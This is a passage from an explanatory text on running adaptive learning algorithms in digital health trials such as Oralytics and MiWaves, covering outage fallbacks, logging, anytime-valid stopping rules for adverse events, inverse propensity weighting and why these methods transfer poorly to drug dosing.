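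| MiWaves | The server ran out of memory twice and crashed the system | Engineers added memory and an automatic warning |
| MiWaves | After staff removed fraudulent participants, the learner assigned one person's treatment to another | Engineers fixed it within a day |

In Oralytics, backups protected the participants from outages better than they protected the data. Two server failures affected about 94 of some 5,500 participant-days (1.7 percent). A more serious fault damaged the stored data of 7 of the 79 participants, so Trella and colleagues excluded all seven from their analysis of the learner.

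For every decision, the system should save the versions of the policy and the code, along with the data that off-policy evaluation needs. *Reproducible workflow for online AI in digital health* (2025) draws on successes and failures in HeartSteps, Oralytics and MiWaves. When an outage triggers a fallback, the system should log the fallback's probability of sending a prompt rather than the policy's. If the policy would have sent a prompt with probability 0.8 but the fallback sent it with probability 0.5, the correct weight for that prompt is $1/0.5=2$. Using the policy's probability would give a weight of $1/0.8=1.25$.

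Updating the policy carries its own risk. Oralytics updated weekly and MiWaves daily, and when an update failed in MiWaves, the system continued with the last working policy. The clinic could also keep the previous policy until the new one has passed automatic checks, such as that every dose probability is within its limits.

### Why repeated looks raise false alarms

Suppose the new dose has an adverse-event rate of 0.06 and the clinic wants to know if that rate changes. At equally spaced checks, it computes an ordinary 95 percent confidence interval and raises an alarm if the interval excludes 0.06. Each check has about a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, but the chance of at least one false alarm grows with the number of checks. Under the usual normal approximation, it is 14 percent after 5 checks, 19 percent after 10 and 32 percent after 50, and a false alarm is eventually certain if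 the clinic never stops checking.

A confidence sequence corrects this. It is a series of intervals $C_1,C_2,\dots$ that satisfies

$$\Pr\big(\theta\in C_t\ \text{for every }t\ge1\big)\ge1-\delta,$$

where $\theta$ is the true value. Inference of this kind is called anytime-valid, because the clinic can look as often as it likes and stop whenever it likes. The confidence ellipsoid for linear bandits already has this property.

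For a stopping rule, the clinic can use a betting test, like the one for logged data but with an alarm that can sound at any time. It starts with a wealth of 1 and bets against the claim that the adverse-event rate is at most 0.10. For each patient on the new dose, it multiplies the wealth by 2 if there is an adverse event and by $8/9$ if there is none. If the rate is exactly 0.10, the bet is fair, since

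$$0.10\times2+0.90\times\tfrac89=1 .$$

If the rate is lower, the clinic loses wealth on average. Ville's inequality then guarantees at most a 5 percent chance that the wealth ever reaches 20. The clinic stops giving the new dose if the wealth reaches 20. After 50 patients, the wealth would be 9.2 with 10 adverse events and 20.7 with 11, so the clinic would stop at 11.

If the true rate were 0.20, the alarm would come after about 70 patients on average. A conventional test of 69 patients would have an 80 percent chance of detecting the same rate, but the clinic could check the results only once, at the end. The betting test is weaker against small excesses because this bet suits a rate near 0.20. At a rate of 0.12, the wealth tends to shrink, so the alarm might never come. Averaging several bets of different sizes helps.

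A long period with few adverse events also delays the alarm. After 100 patients with 4 adverse events, the wealth is about 0.0002. If the rate then rose to 0.20, the wealth would take about 260 more patients to reach the alarm threshold of 20. The clinic can shorten this delay by starting a fresh bet after every 100 patients. With ten bets, each would need a threshold of 200 to keep the overall false-alarm rate at 5 percent, but even with that threshold a fresh bet would detect the rise after about 120 patients.

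The clinic should run separate bets for groups that could be at higher risk. In the earlier example, a tenth of patients have liver disease and the new dose harms half of them, but the overall rate of harm is only 0.068, so a single bet on all patients would probably never raise an alarm. With two separate bets and a threshold of 40 for each, the bet on patients with liver disease would raise an alarm after about 14 of them had received the dose, or about 140 patients overall.

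### Analysing data that a learner collected

Even if the clinic analyses the data only once, at the end, the learner's choices can bias an ordinary average. Suppose the new dose cures half of patients, and the clinic gives it to one patient. If that patient recovers, the next patient gets the new dose with probability 0.8, and otherwise with probability 0.2. The expected value of the average recovery rate among patients on the new dose is then 0.425 instead of 0.50. The average is biased downward because, after a bad first result, the learner is less likely to collect the data that could correct it.

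Inverse propensity weighting removes this bias. The clinic gives the first patient a weight of 1. If the second patient gets the new dose, that patient's weight is 1.25 if the first recovered and 5 if the first did not. The clinic adds the weighted outcomes and divides by 2, the total number of patients. The expected result is exactly 0.50. As with any log, this works only if the clinic has saved the probabilities and none of them is zero.

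The weights make the estimate noisier, and an ordinary standard error can still be wrong. If two doses are equally good, early luck may lead the learner to give most patients one dose in one run and the other dose in the next. The amount of information about each dose then varies at random, and the estimates may not follow a normal distribution even in a large sample. Methods for adaptive experiments adjust the weights to even out this variation. Limits on the probabilities also help. Trella and colleagues used them in Oralytics partly to give later analyses enough statistical power.

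In Oralytics, one person's brushing changed a shared model and therefore the prompts that others received. Participants' data are therefore not independent, and standard errors that assume independence may be too small.

### From prompts to doses

Not all of the safeguards in these trials would work for drugs. An unwanted prompt is usually only annoying, so a learner can keep trying both options on everyone. If the clinic gave every patient each dose with at least a 10 percent probability, at least one in ten patients with liver disease would receive a dose with a 50 percent risk. Trella and colleagues note that when actions can have side effects, as drugs do, the patient's current state restricts which actions are available. The clinic would have to exclude dangerous doses first and randomize only among the rest.

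A coin toss is a reasonable fallback for deciding whether to send a toothbrushing prompt, but not for choosing an unproven dose. In MiWaves, one participant was assigned another's treatment, which counted as a yellow problem and took up to a day to fix. With drugs, the same error could kill someone before an engineer read the warning, so a nurse or pharmacist would have to check every dose before the patient received it.

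Letting clinicians override the learner makes it safer but can bring back hidden confounding, for example if they reject the new dose mostly for frail patients. The clinic should record both the learner's choice and the dose given. It can then compare patients by the learner's random choice, which the clinicians' judgement did not affect. This comparison measures the effect of offering the dose, not of taking it.

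Adverse events also take longer to appear than missed brushing sessions. If they take a month and the clinic gives the new dose to 100 patients a month, another 100 patients will have received it by the time the clinic has all the results that trigger an alarm. At a rate of 0.20, about 20 of them would have adverse events.

The trials are also too small to rule out rare harm. Even if none of the 79 Oralytics participants had been seriously harmed, the 95 percent upper bound on the risk of serious harm would be 3.7 percent. The warfarin study had thousands of patients, but it replayed old records, so it could not test how doctors and software would behave together.

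Intensive care differs even more from these trials. A patient's condition depends on every earlier treatment, so choosing treatments is usually not a bandit problem. The condition can also change within minutes. A 70-day schedule stored on a phone let Oralytics keep running during a two-day outage, but no stored schedule could safely adjust a patient's blood pressure drugs for two days.
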